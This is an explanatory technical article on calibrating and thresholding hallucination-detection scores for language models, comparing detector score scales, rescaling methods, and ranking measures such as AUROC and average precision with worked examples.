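# Calibrating hallucination-detection scores and choosing thresholds

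## What a detection score and a threshold are

A hallucination is output from a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that reads plausibly but is false or isn't supported by the document it should be based on. A hallucination detector is any method that judges whether an output contains one. Most detectors return a numerical score rather than a verdict, so someone has to choose a threshold, the score at which an output is flagged as suspect. Developers can use the flags to hold back doubtful answers or send them to a human, and researchers use the scores to compare detectors.

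### Two senses of hallucination

In one sense, a hallucination is a false statement, judged against the facts rather than a source document. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly released model, for the birthday of the paper's first author and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

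The other sense is lack of support. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces this sense to research on machine translation, where a hallucination was a translation unrelated to the source text. Research on summarization adopted a strict version, in which a passage that the source article does not support counts as hallucinated even if it is true.

Liu and colleagues also give an example where the two senses conflict. A model receives a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. Someone who studies summaries might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies general question answering might not, because it is true. An answer can also follow its source and still be false because the source is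 false, as Belikova and Rykov (2026) note in *Mycelium*.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) define both standards precisely in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. Each standard splits an answer into separate claims. Under reference faithfulness, an answer is hallucinated if the reference text does not support every claim. Under factual correctness, it is hallucinated if at least one claim contradicts the reference, or is a specific, checkable statement (a name, a date, a number) that is untrue. The standards give the same label to a bare correct answer, a wrong answer, and a correct answer with a false detail attached, but different labels to a correct answer with a true detail that the reference doesn't mention.

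That last kind of answer is common enough to make a set of verdicts unreliable. Valjakka and colleagues had a person judge 900 answers for factual correctness, then had several language models judge the same answers. The person found 147 of the 300 answers from Mistral-7B correct. With a prompt worded for faithfulness, GPT-5.4 marked 144 of those 147 as hallucinated. With a prompt worded for factual correctness, it marked only 40 of them, but it now also missed 17 answers that the person had found hallucinated.

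An output's label is the reference verdict on whether it is hallucinated or correct. Every measure of a detector's quality compares the detector with the labels, but labels can also be wrong. When a second person independently judged 300 of the 900 answers, the two people's judgments had a Cohen's kappa of 0.808, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This is strong agreement, but the two people still disagreed on some answers.

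### From score to flag

Formally, a detector is a function that takes a question and an answer and returns 1 if the answer is hallucinated and 0 if it is truthful. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition for a benchmark that runs 16 detectors under the same conditions. In practice, each of the 16 returns a single number per answer, and the benchmark orients these numbers so that a higher one means a higher risk of hallucination. The scores below follow the same convention. Some detectors compute the number by comparing several answers to the same question, some use the probabilities the model gave to its own words, and some use the model's internal states.

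The threshold turns the number into a verdict. For a score *s* and a threshold *t*:

- if *s* ≥ *t*, flag the output as hallucinated;
- if *s* < *t*, let it pass.

An output whose score equals the threshold is flagged, as in *D²HScore* (2025). *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) notes that the choice of threshold determines the final classification, so two people using the same detector with different thresholds can reach different verdicts on the same answers. Belikova and Rykov therefore treat thresholding as part of what a benchmark measures. A published figure for flagged answers depends on both the detector and its threshold.

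Suppose two detectors have each scored ten answers, r1 to r10, of which the first four are labeled hallucinated and the other six correct. Detector A's score is an entropy, which measures how widely a model's answers vary when it answers the same question repeatedly. It is expressed in nats, the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms. Detector B's score is a value between 0 and 1 based on entailment, the relation between a text and a statement that follows from it. For both detectors, a higher score means the answer is more likely to be hallucinated.

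| Answer | Label | Detector A (nats) | Detector B (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | hallucinated | 2.1 | 0.99 |
| r2 | hallucinated | 1.8 | 0.98 |
| r3 | hallucinated | 1.4 | 0.97 |
| r4 | hallucinated | 0.7 | 0.88 |
| r5 | correct | 1.6 | 0.94 |
| r6 | correct | 1.1 | 0.95 |
| r7 | correct | 0.9 | 0.92 |
| r8 | correct | 0.5 | 0.93 |
| r9 | correct | 0.3 | 0.90 |
| r10 | correct | 0.0 | 0.91 |

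Neither column cleanly separates correct answers from hallucinated ones. In A's column, the correct answer r5 scores above the hallucinated r3, and the hallucinated r4 scores in the same range as the correct answers. Real systems can also produce wrong answers with low entropy. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use entropy to detect only what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They distinguish these from the errors of a model that is consistently wrong, for instance because it learned a common misconception. Such a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, so its entropy is low.

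### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

Suppose detector A's threshold is 1.4. Answers r1, r2, r5 and r3 score at least that high, so the detector flags them. Each of the ten answers then falls into one of four groups, depending on its label and whether it was flagged.

| | Flagged (1.4 or more) | Passed (below 1.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 3 hits: r1, r2, r3 | 1 miss: r4 |
| Correct | 1 false alarm: r5 | 5 correct passes: r6 to r10 |

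Statisticians call these true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives. The positive class is the one we are trying to detect, which here is the hallucinated answers. All the usual measures are fractions of these four counts. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives them in the forms below, but does not use the everyday names.

| Measure | Formula | Detector A at 1.4 |
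|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | (hits + misses) / all outputs | 4/10 = 0.40 |
| Precision | hits / (hits + false alarms) | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Recall | hits / (hits + misses) | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Accuracy | (hits + correct passes) / all outputs | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | ½ × [recall + correct passes / (correct passes + false alarms)] | ½ × (3/4 + 5/6) ≈ 0.79 |
| F1 | 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms) | 6/8 = 0.75 |

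Precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags. Moving the threshold usually raises one and lowers the other. At a threshold of 0.7, detector A flags all four hallucinated answers but also raises three false alarms. At 1.7, it raises no false alarms but flags only two of the hallucinated answers.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which simplifies to the formula in the table. A harmonic mean is closer to the smaller of its two numbers than to the larger. Flagging all ten answers would give a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.4. The ordinary average of the two is 0.7, but F1 is 0.57.

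Accuracy is the most natural of these measures, but also the most likely to mislead. Baygin and colleagues construct an example with 10,000 cases, of which 100 are positive. A rule that never flags anything has an accuracy of 0.990, while a screening model that finds 80 of the 100 positives and raises 495 false alarms has an accuracy of only 0.949. Accuracy therefore ranks the useless rule above the model. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on positive and negative cases, regardless of how many there are of each. It is 0.500 for the rule and 0.875 for the model.

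F1 does not count the correct outputs that a detector passes. With 90 hits, 10 misses and 10 false alarms, F1 is 0.900 whether the detector passes no correct outputs or ten thousand. F1 also depends on which class is called positive, so a reported F1 means little unless the positive class is stated. If correct answers are the positive class in the example, the same flags from detector A give an F1 of 10/12, or 0.83, instead of 0.75. In a table of counts from Baygin and colleagues, swapping the positive class raises F1 from 0.727 to 0.984 without changing any decisions.

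Prevalence describes the data rather than the detector, but it affects several of the other numbers. It also varies widely between tasks. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), five language models name software packages that do not exist in 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions. In *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026), five models that answer questions about medical images hallucinate in 44% to 77% of cases. Even within the 900 answers of Valjakka and colleagues, the rate ranges from 30% on one set of questions to 72% on another. Prevalence also depends on which answers are counted. Li and colleagues exclude every answer in which the model abstains, so an "I don't know" does not affect the prevalence in their benchmark.

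Prevalence can change a detector's precision and F1 even when the detector itself stays the same. At a threshold of 1.4, detector A catches three quarters of the hallucinated answers and passes five sixths of the correct ones. Suppose these rates hold for 1,000 outputs, of which only 40 are hallucinated. The detector then has 30 hits and 10 misses, but it also raises false alarms on one sixth of the 960 correct outputs, or 160. Precision falls from 0.75 to 0.16 and F1 from 0.75 to 0.26, while recall and balanced accuracy stay the same and accuracy rises slightly, to 0.83.

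### Three uses of a score

A score can be used for more than flagging. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, separate three kinds of information in a classifier's output: the order of the scores, the decisions made by applying a rule to them, and their size when read as probabilities. Each has a different use, and a score can work well for one and badly for another.

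A fact-checker who has time to check only three of ten answers wants the three most suspicious ones. With detector A, those are r1, r2 and r5. Only the order of the scores matters to her, so multiplying all of A's scores by a hundred wouldn't change her list. The usual measure for this use is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated output scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one.

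A program that must show or withhold each answer as it arrives cannot wait to sort a batch, so it needs a fixed threshold and scores that fall on the right side of it. How far a score lies from the threshold does not affect the decision. If 1 is added to every one of A's scores while the threshold stays at 1.4, eight of the ten answers get a flag instead of four, although their order does not change. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 does not change its AUROC, but doctors who kept their decision threshold would then advise even a woman at extremely high risk against the more extensive operation.

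The most demanding use is to read the score as a probability. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, notes that people who act on a score of 0.8 will take it to mean an 80% chance that the output is hallucinated. A score is calibrated if this reading is correct, so that about 80% of the outputs scored 0.8 are hallucinated. Detector A's scores cannot be probabilities as they stand, since some exceed 1. Detector B's scores lie between 0 and 1, but that does not make them probabilities. All ten are 0.88 or higher, and only four of the ten answers are hallucinated.

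A score can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes a hypothetical model that gives every negative case a score just under 0.5 and every positive case a score just over it. The ranking is perfect, but the probabilities are badly off because the true rates for the two groups are 0 and 1. Conversely, a detector that gave 0.4 to each of the ten answers in the example would be calibrated, because four in ten are hallucinated, but its scores would not help identify which four.

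Baygin and colleagues show a less extreme case with 5,000 simulated cases with known true probabilities. They stretch the probabilities away from 0.5 in one version and compress them toward 0.5 in another, so that a true 73% becomes 88% in the first and 62% in the second. Both altered versions rank the cases exactly as the original does and lead to the same decisions at a threshold of 0.5, with an accuracy of 0.769, but only the original gives the right probabilities. Real detectors' scores can also be wrong as probabilities. One of the six methods in *HalluScan* has the second-best AUROC, a modest 0.638, and gives most outputs scores between 0.05 and 0.20. If those scores were accurate probabilities, at most 20% of these outputs would be hallucinations, but the actual rates in that range were 39% to 69%.

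## Why raw scores from different detectors cannot be compared

Detector A gives answer r7 a score of 0.9 and detector B gives it 0.92, but the similarity is a coincidence. A's score is an entropy of 0.9 nats, which corresponds to about 2.5 equally common answers (e^0.9 ≈ 2.5) and is a middling score for A. B's 0.92 is among its four lowest scores. You need to know the formula behind a score to interpret it, and the formulas in common use measure quite different things.

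### Scores from token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability based on the text before it. The simplest detectors work from these probabilities. Inverse perplexity is their geometric mean over the N tokens of an answer:

inverse perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

The geometric mean of the token probabilities for a two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 is √0.36 = 0.6. Valentin, Fu and colleagues (2024) use this mean as a confidence score in *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs*, so a high value suggests that the answer is correct. Li and colleagues use its reciprocal, perplexity, which is 1.67 for the same two tokens, and a high value suggests that the answer is wrong. Perplexity starts at 1 and has no upper limit, although their code caps it at 10 billion. The two scores carry the same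 information, but they run in opposite directions and have different ranges.

The root in the formula corrects for length. Without it, ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each would score 0.35 and a hundred such tokens 0.00003. But averaging reduces the effect of a single doubtful token in a long answer. Suppose an answer contains one doubtful token, say a wrong year, with a probability of 0.05, and all its other tokens have a probability of 0.99. If the answer has five tokens, its inverse perplexity is 0.54. If it has fifty, it is 0.93, so the wrong year barely affects the score. Some detectors use the lowest token probability instead, which would be 0.05 in both cases. This minimum can fall but never rise as tokens are added, so long answers tend to get lower scores.

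Wording affects these scores too. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* points out that one idea can be expressed in many ways. A model may assign a high probability to a fact but divide it among several phrasings, so each phrasing gets a low score. The score also depends on which model supplies the probabilities. When those of the model that wrote the answer aren't available, a second model can supply them, but the score then measures how probable the text is under the second model. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, tried this with text from GPT-3 and found that it worked noticeably worse than using GPT-3's own probabilities.

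### Scores from repeated answers

Semantic entropy gets around the wording problem by counting meanings. The detector samples K answers to the same question and puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other. If p₁ to p_M are the shares of the K answers that fall into the M groups, the score is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_M ln p_M)

H ranges from 0, when all the answers agree, to ln K, when no two agree. This maximum is about 1.6 for five samples and 2.3 for ten, so a score of 1.6 means complete disagreement if the detector took five samples but only partial disagreement if it took ten. Detector A's score of 2.1 for r1 could not occur with five samples.

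The number of samples also limits how many different scores are possible. Five answers can form only seven combinations of group sizes, so H must be 0, 0.50, 0.67, 0.95, 1.05, 1.33 or 1.61. Many outputs will tie, and moving a threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 doesn't change which outputs are flagged. Li and colleagues weight each sampled answer by its probability where they can, which allows values in between, but the maximum is still ln K.

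An entropy score also depends on the base of the logarithm. Base 2 gives entropy in bits, which makes every score 1.44 times as large as with natural logarithms. If someone computed detector A's scores in bits and kept the threshold of 1.4, A would flag five answers instead of four, because the score for r6 would rise from 1.1 to 1.6.

Entropy also depends on the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. At a temperature of 0, the model gives the same answer every time, so the entropy is always 0. Li and colleagues sample at 1.0 and *HalluScan* at 0.7, so their entropies would not be comparable even if they used the same model, questions and number of samples.

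SelfCheckGPT (Manakul et al.) checks each sentence of the original answer against further samples, 20 in the paper's experiments. One variant asks a language model whether each sample supports the sentence, then averages the replies, counting yes as 0, no as 1 and anything else as 0.5. If every reply is yes or no, 20 samples allow 21 different scores between 0 and 1. Another variant builds a simple word-frequency model from the samples, and its score has no upper limit, so even variants of the same method do not share a scale.

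Scoring a whole answer requires a rule for combining its sentence scores. Valentin and colleagues take the average, while Li and colleagues take the highest. If four sentences score 0.1 and a fifth scores 0.8, the average is 0.24 and the maximum is 0.8. Adding a sentence never lowers the maximum, but the average can stay low even when one sentence is bad. Valentin and colleagues also test a score called similarity degree, which adds up an answer's similarity to each of the other samples, so doubling the number of samples roughly doubles the score.

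All these scores measure whether a model's answers agree, not whether they are true. Valentin and colleagues give the example of a model that, when asked for a lunch recipe, describes a tomato soup in one answer and a quinoa salad in another. The instructions contradict each other, yet neither answer contains a hallucination. The scores rise when a question has many good answers and stay low when the model always repeats the same mistake.

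### Scores from entailment models

Several of these methods rely on an entailment model, a smaller language model that reads two texts and gives three probabilities summing to 1: that the first text entails the second, that it contradicts it, or that it does neither (the neutral class). What to do with the neutral class is up to the designer of the detector. Suppose the model compares a claim with a passage and returns 0.04 for entailment, 0.06 for contradiction and 0.90 for neutral. Three published formulas turn these numbers into very different scores:

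| Formula | Used by | Score |
|---|---|---|
| contradiction | Li and colleagues, in their version of SelfCheckGPT | 0.06 |
| contradiction / (contradiction + entailment) | Manakul and colleagues | 0.60 |
| 1 − entailment | *HalluScan* | 0.96 |

All three scores lie between 0 and 1, and a high score means a suspect claim. But when a passage doesn't mention a claim, the formula in the top row gives the claim a low score, while the one in the bottom row gives it a score near 1. Which is right depends partly on how hallucination is defined. Under the faithfulness standard, an unmentioned claim counts as hallucinated. The bottom formula would produce scores like Detector B's, which are all 0.88 or higher, if the passages rarely covered the answers, whether or not the answers were true.

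### Self-assessments, judges and probes

A detector can also ask a language model directly. For P(True), it shows a model the question and the answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and reads the probabilities of the words "True" and "False" as the model's next token:

P(True) = p("True") / [p("True") + p("False")]

Higher values of P(True) indicate that an answer is more likely to be correct, so Li and colleagues subtract P(True) from 1 to make high values indicate hallucination. P(True) is the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False", which leaves out all other tokens. If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.02 and "False" 0.01, P(True) is 0.67, although 97% of the probability went to other tokens. How well the score works also depends on the question put to the model. When Valentin and colleagues asked whether an answer was correct, the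 resulting score was the best single one on two of their four datasets. On FEVER, a set of claims paired with source documents, asking about contradictions between the claim and the document worked better.

Confidence stated in words is even simpler, since the model just writes a number between 0 and 1. A model that writes one decimal place can produce only eleven scores. *HalluScan* has the model rate each claim in its answer from 1 to 10, divides the average by 10 and subtracts the result from 1. Since the lowest rating is 1, this score cannot exceed 0.9. Valentin and colleagues note that some models decline to give a number.

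A judge is a language model that gives a verdict on an answer. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) allow the judge three replies and score "incorrect" as 0, "not sure" as 0.5 and "correct" as 1. With so few values, almost every output has the same score as many others, and most changes to the threshold have no effect. At a threshold of exactly 0.5, however, whether unsure answers are flagged depends on how we treat scores equal to the threshold. Bouchard and Chauhan flag only scores below the threshold, so an unsure answer passes. If we subtract the scores from 1 and flag everything at or above 0.5, the same answer is flagged. *HalluScan* instead scores the share of an answer's claims that the judge finds unsupported, so an answer with one claim can score only 0 or 1, while an answer with ten claims has eleven possible scores.

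Trained probes are small classifiers that use a model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it writes, to predict whether an output is hallucinated. A probe learns from labeled outputs and returns a probability for the hallucinated class, but that probability depends on the training data and settings. HaloScope, one of the detectors in Li and colleagues' benchmark, gives the two classes equal total weight in its final training step. If 10% of the training outputs are in the hallucinated class, each of them counts as much as nine correct ones. A well-fitted classifier would then give a score of 0.5 to a group of outputs in which only one in ten is hallucinated.

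A probe's name isn't a reliable guide to what its score means either. The semantic entropy probe was designed to predict semantic entropy, but Li and colleagues train theirs on hallucination labels, so it returns a class probability. EigenScore also uses activations but requires no training. It measures how far the activations for several sampled answers spread out, then takes the logarithm of that measure, which makes the lowest possible score −3 in Li and colleagues' version.

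Ranges and directions already rule out a common threshold for many pairs of detectors:

| Score | Range | A high value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1 upward | hallucinated |
| Inverse perplexity | 0 to 1 | correct |
| Semantic entropy, K samples | 0 to ln K | hallucinated |
| SelfCheckGPT with an entailment model | 0 to 1 | hallucinated |
| Similarity degree, K other answers | 0 to K | correct |
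| P(True) or stated confidence | 0 to 1 | correct |
| Judge with three replies | 0, 0.5 or 1 | correct |
| Trained probe | 0 to 1 | hallucinated |
| EigenScore | −3 upward | hallucinated |

### Six detectors on one nominal scale

It is easy to define detector scores so that they share a range and direction. In *HalluScan*, Ahmed Cherif uses formulas that run from 0 to 1 for all six detectors, with higher scores for suspect outputs. The detectors are self-consistency (how much the claims in five sampled answers overlap), self-evaluation, semantic entropy, a judge, an entailment model, and retrieval-augmented verification, which compares the claims with passages retrieved from outside sources. Cherif had each of four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters answer 50 questions from each of three datasets, which gave 600 outputs.

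The methods' scores still fell in different ranges. Self-consistency gave most outputs scores between 0.05 and 0.20. Even the eighth of outputs it scored highest averaged only 0.43, although 73% of them were hallucinated. The entailment model scored 74% of all outputs between 0.9 and 1.0, largely regardless of whether they were hallucinated, and retrieval-augmented verification gave nearly every output about 0.94. A shared cut-off of 0.5 would flag at least 74% of outputs with the entailment model and fewer than one in eight with self-consistency. This difference comes from where each method's scores cluster, and is little evidence of which method is better at finding hallucinations.

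Cherif also reports that semantic entropy, the judge and retrieval-augmented verification tended to score correct outputs slightly higher than hallucinated ones, the opposite of the intended direction. He suggests that this happened with semantic entropy because small models tend to settle on a common misconception when they are wrong and express the answer in varied ways when they are right. The other two detectors gave nearly constant scores, which separated the classes poorly in either direction. He reversed all three by subtracting the scores from 1.

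Reversing the scores doesn't fully correct the problem, because for two detectors the right direction depended on the questions. With reversed scores, retrieval-augmented verification has an AUROC of 0.454 over all 600 outputs, so without the reversal it would have been 0.546, slightly better than chance. Yet within two of the three datasets, the reversed scores do better, with AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.62. Reversing semantic entropy raises its AUROC from 0.30 to 0.70 on one dataset, but on another the reversed scores have an AUROC of 0.45, so the original direction was better. The paper also states that reversing a score doesn't affect its calibration or the order of outputs within a method. Both claims are wrong, because reversal turns a 0.9 into a 0.1 and gives the highest-scoring output the lowest score.

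The exact figures call for caution because the study is a single run with small models, and larger ones may behave differently. The labels come from automatic matching with reference answers. Hallucinations made up 93% of outputs on one dataset, 74% on another and 2.5% on the third, where only five outputs were hallucinated, all from one model. The hallucination rate for a band of scores therefore depends heavily on which dataset supplied the outputs in that band. Cherif attributes the entailment model's scores near 1 to its tendency to rate fluent text as well supported, but under his own formula, strong support gives a score near 0. Either the code differs from the formula or the explanation is mistaken. The bunching of scores doesn't depend on any of these problems, and anyone can check for it in their own scores.

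### Why rescaling to 0–1 does not help

UQLM, the Python toolkit that accompanies Bouchard and Chauhan's paper, is a practical attempt to put detectors on a common scale. It converts every score to a confidence between 0 and 1, where higher means more trustworthy, and flags the outputs below a threshold. Some scores already have this form. Cosine similarity, which compares the numerical representations of two texts and runs from −1 to 1, becomes (similarity + 1)/2. Semantic entropy becomes

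1 − H / ln(m + 1)

where m is the number of extra answers sampled besides the original. In their experiments m is 15, so the detector works with 16 answers.

Suppose the 16 answers are numbers, eight of them 12 and the other eight 15. Exact match rate, another UQLM score, is the share of extra answers identical to the original. Seven of the 15 match, so the confidence is 0.47. The entropy of an even split is ln 2, so the entropy-based confidence is 1 − ln 2/ln 16 = 0.75. With a threshold of 0.5, the answer is flagged under exact match rate but passes under the entropy-based score, although both scores use the same 16 answers.

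On the entropy scale, a score of 0.5 means that the entropy is half of ln 16, or ln 4, which is the entropy of four equally common meanings. If there were only four answers in total, 0.5 would correspond to two equally common meanings. On the cosine scale, 0.5 corresponds to an average similarity of zero, so a threshold of 0.5 flags an answer only if its average similarity to the others is negative.

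Bouchard and Chauhan compare scorers at shared thresholds in one analysis. They keep only the answers whose confidence exceeds a threshold, which they raise from 0 to 0.9 in steps, and compute the accuracy of those answers. On NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, a threshold of 0.6 on their best consistency-based score raises the accuracy of Gemini 1.0 Pro's answers from 0.28 to 0.63. This is good evidence that the score is useful, but weaker evidence that one scorer beats another, because each may keep a different share of the answers at the same threshold, and a scorer that keeps very few can more easily look accurate. Bouchard and Chauhan write that the choice of threshold depends on the scorer and the dataset, and for their F1 results they choose one for each scorer separately.

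People often use a cruder method called min–max rescaling, which stretches whatever scores a detector produced until they fill the range from 0 to 1:

rescaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

For detector A, the lowest score is 0.0 and the highest 2.1, so a rescaled 0.5 corresponds to 1.05 nats. For detector B, it corresponds to 0.935. Here is how the two detectors compare under three shared cut-offs:

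| Shared cut-off | F1 of detector A | F1 of detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on the raw scores | 0.667, or 0.727 if r8 passes | 0.571 |
| 0.95 on the raw scores | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| 0.5 after min–max rescaling | 0.667 | 0.667 |

At a raw threshold of 0.5, detector B flags all ten answers. Detector A flags eight, including r8, which scores exactly 0.5. If only scores above the threshold were flagged, A would not flag r8 and its F1 would rise to 0.727. Under either rule, A looks better at 0.5, while B looks better at 0.95. After min–max rescaling they tie, because both now flag r1, r2, r3, r5 and r6. These results don't establish which detector is better, and both reach a higher F1 at other thresholds.

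The tie is also fragile, because min–max rescaling depends entirely on the lowest and highest scores. If we add an eleventh answer, r11, that is correct and that detector B scores at 0.10, B's range becomes 0.10 to 0.99, and a rescaled 0.5 corresponds to a raw score of 0.545. All ten original answers score above that, so B flags them all again and its F1 drops back to 0.571, though none of their raw scores has changed. The effect can be far worse with perplexity, where one garbled output that reaches Li and colleagues' cap of 10 billion would push the rescaled score of every ordinary output to almost exactly 0. In a running system, a new answer can also fall outside the old range and get a rescaled score below 0 or above 1.

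A cut-off at the median score avoids the problem with extreme scores. Valentin and colleagues use this cut-off and say that any other threshold could be used in practice. But a median cut-off flags about half the outputs, regardless of how many are hallucinated. On the *HalluScan* dataset with five hallucinated outputs in 200, a detector would flag about 100 outputs, so its precision could not exceed about 5%.

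Min–max rescaling is strictly increasing, which means that it keeps the outputs in the same order. Any strictly increasing rescaling therefore leaves the AUROC unchanged. It also leaves the same outputs flagged, provided that the threshold is rescaled in the same way. A threshold of 1.05 nats flags the same outputs as a rescaled threshold of 0.5.

Rescaling detector A's scores to the range from 0 to 1 does not by itself give 0.5 a meaning, because infinitely many formulas would do this and keep the scores in the same order. With *s*/(1 + *s*), 0.5 corresponds to 1 nat, and F1 at that cut-off is 0.667. With 1 − e^(−*s*), it corresponds to 0.69 nats, and F1 is 0.727. The scores alone give no reason to prefer either formula. For 0.5 to mean an even chance of hallucination, you have to fit the rescaling to labeled outputs.

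Some common transformations don't preserve the order of the scores. Rounding or capping scores creates ties that no later rescaling can undo, and subtracting them from 1 reverses their order.

### What to check before comparing detectors

Problems of this kind are easy to find with a modest set of labeled outputs. A good first step is to plot a histogram of each detector's scores, with hallucinated and correct outputs in different colors, to see where the scores bunch and how far the two classes overlap. The bin width should suit the detector, because bins 0.1 wide put nine of detector B's ten scores into a single bar.

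The next step is to check that each detector gives higher scores to hallucinated answers. Detector A's median score is 1.6 for hallucinated answers and 0.7 for correct ones, and detector B's medians are 0.975 and 0.925, so both have the right direction. The results in *HalluScan* are a reason to repeat this check for each type of question. If a detector is reversed, the decision to flip its scores should be based on validation data, because flipping them based on test results uses the test labels to improve the detector. Li and colleagues use only training labels to set the direction of two of their detectors.

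The next check is how many distinct values the scores take and how many outputs share the most common one. If 60% of the outputs have a semantic entropy of exactly 0, a threshold can flag either at most 40% of the outputs or all of them, so it cannot flag 70%. A judge with two possible replies has only one useful threshold, and any comparison with a finer-grained detector has to allow for that.

The share of missing scores is easy to overlook because software often fills the gaps. When Li and colleagues' code can't read a stated confidence, it records 0.5, which can't be told apart from a stated confidence of 0.5. Their self-evaluation detector uses token probabilities when they are available and otherwise records 0 or 1 from the text of the reply, so one column can mix two kinds of score. Several of their probes return an invalid score when the activations they need are missing. If an evaluation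 drops those outputs for only one detector, it compares the detectors on different answers. It's safer to report the number of missing scores for each detector, and either compare detectors only on outputs that all of them scored or state a rule for handling the missing scores.

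## Ranking detectors without a threshold

Scores on different scales still put the answers in an order, and we can compare the orders directly. Here are the two detectors' rankings, from the most suspicious answer to the least, with H for a hallucinated answer and C for a correct one:

- Detector A: H H C H C C H C C C
- Detector B: H H H C C C C C C H

A perfect detector would rank all four H's first. Detector A ranks one correct answer, r5, too high and one hallucinated answer, r4, too low. Detector B makes one big mistake by ranking r4 last. Of the two standard measures of a ranking, AUROC is higher for A (0.833 vs. 0.75) and AUC-PR is higher for B (0.85 vs. 0.830).

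### Building the two curves

Both measures are areas under curves produced by the same procedure. The threshold starts so high that the detector flags nothing, then drops past one answer's score at a time. Each step gives a value for recall, precision and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct answers that the detector flags.

| Answers flagged | A: recall | A: false-alarm rate | A: precision | B: recall | B: false-alarm rate | B: precision |
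|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
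| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate. It starts at the bottom left, where the detector flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. Each hallucinated answer flagged moves the curve up by a quarter, and each correct answer flagged moves it right by a sixth. A's curve has a height of 0.5 for the first sixth, 0.75 for the next third and 1 for the last half, so the area under it is 0.083 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.833. B's curve stays at 0.75 all the way across, so its area is 0.75.

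Counting pairs gives the same numbers. Pairing each of the four hallucinated answers with each of the six correct ones gives 24 pairs. A ranks the correct answer higher in four of them (r5 above r3, and r5, r6 and r7 above r4), so it orders 20/24 pairs correctly. B gets six pairs wrong, all involving r4, so it orders 18/24 correctly.

The precision–recall curve plots precision against recall. The most common way to compute its area is average precision:

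average precision = Σ (increase in recall) × (precision after the increase)

Recall increases only when the threshold passes a hallucinated answer, so if no scores are tied, average precision is the mean of the precisions at those steps. For A it is (1 + 1 + 3/4 + 4/7)/4 = 0.830, and for B it is (1 + 1 + 1 + 4/10)/4 = 0.850.

### Why the two areas disagree

The detectors match in the table except at three flags, where B is ahead, and at seven, eight and nine flags, where A is ahead. AUROC gives every wrongly ordered pair the same weight, wherever it occurs in the ranking. A's one mistake near the top therefore adds only one wrong pair. A also ranks r4 low, but B ranks it even lower, which adds three more wrong pairs to B's total than to A's.

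Average precision weights the same mistakes differently. The one correct answer above r3 lowers A's precision at r3 from 1 to 0.75. Moving r4 from seventh place to tenth lowers the precision at r4 only from 0.57 to 0.40, because the list already contains several false alarms by then. Average precision therefore depends mostly on keeping false alarms out of the top of the list, and it drops only a little more when a detector ranks a hallucination far too low than when it ranks it slightly too low.

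Two formulas show the relationship. Set the threshold at each hallucinated answer's score in turn, note the false-alarm rate and the share of all answers flagged, and average over the hallucinated answers:

AUROC = 1 − average of (false-alarm rate)

average precision = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of (false-alarm rate / share flagged)

Dividing by the share flagged means that an early false alarm lowers the score a lot. Someone who checks the three most suspicious answers would want detector B, which finds three hallucinations where A finds two. A would be better for finding every hallucination, because it needs seven checks and B needs ten.

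### Baselines and prevalence

Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, because a hallucinated answer is as likely to score below a correct one as above it. They give an AUC-PR close to the prevalence, because the answers flagged at any threshold contain about the same share of hallucinations as the whole dataset. For the ten answers, the AUC-PR baseline is about 0.4.

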